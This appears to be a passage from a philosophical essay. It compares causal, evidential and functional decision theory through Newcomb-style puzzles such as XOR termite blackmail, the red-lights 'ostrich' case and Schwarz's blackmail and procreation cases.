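Causal decision theorists could also amend the theory. They could require ratifiable choices, but the offer has no ratifiable choice unless the buyer can randomise, and not even then if the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will randomise. They could instead have the buyer follow on Tuesday the plan he would have chosen on Monday. This saves the 20 cents but not the quarter lost in the single offer, where there is no Monday. It also makes the advice depend on irrelevant earlier choices. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans the agent on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. On one version of the amended theory, the agent takes one box because it had the peppermint decision to make before the scan.

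A third amendment works better. The buyer uses several probability distributions, including one under which B1 is probably empty and another under which B2 is probably empty, and judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it. Both boxes then look like bad purchases, so he declines. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing pays $1,000 more under every distribution. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their offer a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT. That seems fair if the theory requires a single probability distribution, but the offer doesn't show that two-boxing is wrong.

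### A letter about termites

EDT agents can lose money by choosing actions because they would be good news. Soares and Fallenstein gave the first version of the problem, in which a program that trades shares would lose $150 million if there were a scandal. The program assigns the scandal a probability of only 0.4 per cent, but a researcher who has its source code can extract large sums from it when there is no scandal.

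Yudkowsky and Soares tell a simpler story, called XOR blackmail. A woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor, known to be honest, finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts what she would do on receiving a letter from him. He sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

- She has no termites and will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter.
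- She has termites and will not pay.

The letter explains this rule. In logic, "XOR" means "exactly one of the two". Yudkowsky objects in *Termite dilemma* that people do not normally call this blackmail, and the predictor neither brought the termites nor threatens to. If the predictor never errs, there are four possible results.

| | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | Letter comes, she loses $1,000 | No letter, she loses $1,000,000 |
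| She would refuse | No letter, she loses nothing | Letter comes, she loses $1,000,000 |

Let t be the probability of termites before any letter comes. A disposition to pay costs her

(1 − t) × $1,000

on average and never saves her anything.

Suppose the letter arrives and she follows EDT. Given the letter, paying is conclusive evidence that she has no termites, and refusing is conclusive evidence that she has them:

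E[V | letter, pay] = −$1,000

E[V | letter, refuse] = −$1,000,000

She pays, and by the same reasoning she would meet any demand below a million.

A CDT agent refuses because the termites are either there already or not, so paying only makes her $1,000 poorer. An FDT agent compares what would happen if her decision procedure returned "pay" or "refuse" when she read such a letter. Her output affects whether the letter comes but not whether she has termites, so she refuses too. They still disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. If both have termites and received the letter, the CDT agent says that she would have been $1,000 poorer with the same letter and termites, which would mean the infallible predictor had made a mistake. The FDT agent says that the letter would never have come.

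The usual repairs to EDT do not stop an EDT agent from paying. Ellery Eells argued in his "tickle defence" that an agent can feel the desires behind its choice, so the choice gives no further evidence about what caused them. This may explain why an EDT agent can smoke in the lesion case, but the woman with the letter pays even if she knows her own desires perfectly. Requiring a ratifiable choice doesn't help either, because refusing would still be terrible news when she is sure of paying.

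Yudkowsky and Soares find a related fault in EDT that doesn't require a predictor. An agent can take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it would have done, and it then needs a $1,000 check-up. If an EDT agent believes that it almost always takes $1, it treats taking $100 as evidence that a cosmic ray has hit it and that it will lose $900 overall. It therefore takes the $1, which makes its belief about itself accurate. If it had started out believing that it almost always takes $100, the same reasoning would have led it to take the $100.

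### How evidentialists can defend paying

Among people who have received the letter, those who paid lost $1,000 and those who refused lost $1,000,000. An evidentialist can therefore argue that anyone holding the letter should prefer to be among those who paid.

Before the letter arrives, EDT instead advises committing to refuse, because the commitment is then no evidence about termites and saves (1 − t) × $1,000 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss the same change of advice in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and list XOR blackmail as a similar case. They think evidentialists can defend the change much as causalists defend paying to be bound to one-box. In XOR blackmail, the letter arrives between the two decisions, and the woman's response then becomes evidence about termites.

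They judge CDT's inconsistency in the cancelled sale to be worse, partly because no such event occurs between Monday and Tuesday and partly because the inconsistency leads to a sure loss. The second difference seems smaller than the first, because EDT can lead to a sure loss too. Suppose an EDT agent expects to pay if a letter comes and cannot bind herself to refuse. If t is 10 per cent, receiving her post will cost her $900 on average, so she would accept an offer to block it for $500. With or without termites, she is then $500 poorer than if she had refused both the offer and the demand. This loss is as certain as the CDT buyer's 20 cents, so the evidentialist has to rely on the letter's arrival to explain why the EDT agent's inconsistency is excusable and the CDT buyer's is not.

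### Paying to see more red lights

David Lewis accused EDT of recommending an irrational policy of managing the news, saying it "commends the ostrich as rational". In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with the charge but think Newcomb's problem cannot establish it, because FDT also recommends taking one box there, without treating an act as more valuable for the news it brings. In the case they offer instead, the agent is the only predictor.

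John's captors toss a fair coin in private. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. First, they put him in a cell for two rounds and show him a light in each. If the coin landed heads, each light is green with probability 0.9 and otherwise red. If it landed tails, the probabilities are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later light is red. His captors then erase his memory. He is certain that he would make the same choice every time he saw red. He now sees a red light and does not know which round it is.

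To avoid a dispute about evidence, a second coin toss determines which of the two lights is bright and which is dim. Suppose this light is dim. If John's policy is not to pay, a dim light is red with probability 0.9 after tails and 0.1 after heads, so he assigns torture a probability of 0.9.

If his policy is to pay, the answer changes. When the dim light comes first, the probabilities are the same as before. When it comes second, it is red if the first light was red, because he rigged the device, and it may also be red by chance after a green one. That gives 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 after tails and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 after heads. Averaging over the two rounds, he sees a dim red light with probability 0.945 after tails and 0.145 after heads, so

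P(torture | dim red, pay) = 0.945 / (0.945 + 0.145) ≈ 0.867

An EDT agent pays, because a fall from 90 to 86.7 per cent is worth far more to John than a dollar. CDT and FDT agents keep the dollar, because neither the act nor the decision procedure that produces it affects the coin.

Paying the dollar only adds red lights. It raises their average number by 45 per cent after heads and by 5 per cent after tails, so each one becomes slightly weaker evidence of torture. But whether or not they pay, 59 per cent of people in John's position see red at least once, and about 84 per cent of those are tortured. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a migraine-prediction company to add false warnings, so that each warning is less alarming. EDT would not recommend buying such a service for the future, because it leaves the risk of migraines unchanged. But learning that one had already bought it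 would be good news, and John pays now to get evidence that he paid before.

EDT agents will sometimes pay to avoid information for a better reason than John's. Suppose that someone will reveal whether box B is full in Newcomb's problem unless the agent pays $1. Once she knows the contents, she will take both boxes, and a reliable predictor will have foreseen this and left box B empty. She pays so that she won't make that choice later, whereas John has no later choice that he wants to prevent.

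Evidentialists have some replies. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that a ratifiability requirement would plausibly stop John from paying, though they distrust such requirements because they sometimes forbid every act. Some philosophers also hold that a red light tells John only that he sees red at least once. On that view, paying does not change his probability of torture in the original case, which is why the second coin is needed. Anyone who thinks memory loss makes a person irrational can replace the two rounds with a pair of twins. Arif Ahmed would reserve the word "ostrich-like" for manipulating one's beliefs directly, such as by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine, which EDT does not recommend. EDT may not be ostrich-like in that sense, but John is still paying only for news.

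### Keeping the dollar and being ruined

The cases against FDT concern agents who give up something they could plainly have had. In one of Schwarz's cases, a blackmailer will reveal something ruinous that a person has done unless he pays $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay. An FDT agent refuses, because people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, since the agent is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be.

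A commenter on Schwarz's post pointed out that FDT may recommend paying. Suppose ruin costs $100,000, and the blackmailer approaches everyone who would pay and mistakenly approaches each person who would refuse with probability e. A policy of refusing loses e × $100,000 on average, and a policy of paying loses $1, so FDT recommends refusing only if e is below 1 in 100,000. Schwarz replied that one blackmailer that reliable is enough for his purpose. He may be right, but the example is persuasive because $1 is so little, and a smaller demand requires a more reliable blackmailer.

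He also suggests a different way to deter blackmailers: give a CDT agent enough pride that it prefers ruin to submission. Defenders of FDT object that this changes the problem, because it changes what the agent wants.

Another commenter removed the threat. In Schwarz's reconstruction, Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She can do nothing to him if he refuses. She convinces him that on Monday she had worked out what FDT would recommend on Friday, and that she would have given him only $10 if it had recommended keeping the money. A CDT or EDT agent keeps the $20. An FDT agent gives back the $9, because an agent who returns it ends up with $11 and one who would keep the money gets only $10.

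Defenders can answer both cases the same way. FDT agents do better on average with FDT's recommendation than they would with the opposite one, and they lose by refusing or paying only if we hold fixed something that depends on that recommendation. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* replies that this answers a different question. According to the paper, nobody disputes that agents who take one box get richer on average, but a theory of rational choice should say what to do once one is in the situation, where an agent cares only about what the act will bring about.

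### Schwarz's procreation case

An appeal to the better policy is less convincing in another of Schwarz's cases. A man is deciding whether to have children and is sure that they would make his life miserable. He would rather exist miserably than not at all, and he has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT.

Suppose that a good life is worth 100, a miserable one 80 and never existing 0, and let r be the probability that his father's choice came from the same procedure. An FDT agent supposes first that FDT recommends having children, which is worth 80. It then supposes that FDT recommends against it, in which case he exists only with probability 1 − r, and the expected value is

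(1 − r) × 100

If r is above 0.2, he has children and is miserable. A CDT agent with the same father has no children and a good life, and both agents already exist whatever they decide.

One reply in the comments was that the story is impossible, because the father had no reason to make himself miserable unless his own existence depended on the choice in the same way. That would require a grandfather who followed FDT, and so on back to some ancestor who should have refused. Schwarz answered that the son merely has reason to believe his father faced the same choice, and that a probability is enough for CDT and EDT to analyse the case without paradox. He asked for an equally careful application of FDT and said he had not seen one.

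A better reply is that the two agents in the story face different problems. The father follows FDT whoever the son is, so an FDT son's existence depends on which theory he follows, while a CDT son's does not. If the father instead followed the same theory as his son, the CDT agent's father would have had no children, and no CDT agent would exist to enjoy the good life. Yudkowsky and Soares propose the same substitution for copy games, and it has the same weakness here, because it replaces the original problem with one in which a defender of CDT denies that the agents had equal chances.

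The reply shows that the procreation case is closer to a tailored problem than the termite letter is. The rule about the father refers to a specific theory, as did the rule for filling the boxes by simulating TDT, and an FDT agent with grounds to regard its father's procedure as different from its own would decline to have children. But the son also has the better option available, and taking it would not make his father vanish. Alice's rule refers to a specific theory too, since she responds to what FDT recommends rather than to what Fred would do. The $1 blackmail is a cleaner case because the blackmailer predicts whoever he might approach, so editing a comment in the FDT agent's program would not help.

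### Richer than whom?

In each of these cases, one can ask the loser why he is not richer. Gibbard and Harper answered this question about Newcomb's problem by saying that irrational people will get rich if someone predicts irrational behaviour well and rewards it richly. Lewis's two-boxers likewise say that they never had a chance at the million.

As with Skalse's boxes, the verdict in these cases usually depends on whom we compare. The table uses a nearly perfect blackmailer.

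| | Everyone who might face the problem | People with the same information | People in the same circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two boxes at $1 | Decliners ahead, by $0.25 | Decliners ahead, by $0.25 | Decliners ahead if one box is full, buyers if both are |
| Termite letter | Refusers ahead, by (1 − t) × $1,000 | Payers ahead, by $999,000 | Refusers ahead without termites, level with them |
| Blackmail for $1 | Refusers ahead | Payers ahead, by $99,999 | Payers ahead, by $99,999 |
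| Alice's $9 | Those who keep it ahead, by $9 | Those who keep it ahead, by $9 | Those who keep it ahead, by $9 |

FDT's advice does best in every row of the first column except Alice's, and EDT's does best in every row of the second. CDT's does best in the third, except in its own problem case. To check that exception, suppose that half of all CDT agents buy B1 and half buy B2, and that the seller's only mistakes are naming the wrong box. Among the CDT agents who find B1 empty and B2 full, three quarters lose $1 and one quarter gain $2, an average loss of 25 cents. Anyone who declined in that position lost nothing. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxers do better whatever the boxes contain, so Gibbard and Harper's answer defends CDT more fully there than here.

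Isaacs and Levinstein similarly turn the complaint against EDT. Ahmed and Huw Price had defended EDT by arguing that one-boxing has a higher average return, that everyone can see this, and that CDT therefore recommends an option that foreseeably does worse. The same argument applied to John's red lights shows that not paying foreseeably does better, so EDT fails the test its defenders use against CDT. An evidentialist could reply that John should compare red lights rather than people, but it is hard to see why anyone facing torture would care about the average per light.

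Wells proposed his equal-opportunity test to make the comparison fair. In his case against EDT, a series of decisions, predictions and coin tosses guarantees that an EDT agent ends up poorer than a CDT agent. Isaacs and Levinstein, citing Ahmed, explain that the argument works only if the two agents have different beliefs about their own later choices. The agents therefore face different decision problems, and EDT may not be to blame for the loss.

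A defender of CDT cannot use Ahmed's answer to explain the buyer's loss in the two-box case. An agent who knows that he follows CDT expects to buy and thinks that one box is probably empty. An agent who knows that he follows EDT expects to decline and thinks that both are probably full. Their opportunities also differ, because the decliner usually has $6 in front of him and the buyer $3. But each could have kept his dollar whatever the boxes contained, so unequal opportunities do not explain why the buyer ends up with less than he brought. They also do not explain the loss of the woman who pays for good news about termites, since she too could have kept her money.

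This argument is better than one that compares winnings in Newcomb's problem, but it still requires a view about which loss matters. A causal decision theorist can insist that the buyer had good reason to expect a gain of 50 cents, just as an evidentialist can insist that nobody holding the letter should want to be a refuser. A causal decision theorist who finds the average loss of 25 cents unacceptable can decline the offer by adopting the rule that judges each option by its worst probability distribution, and she will still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.
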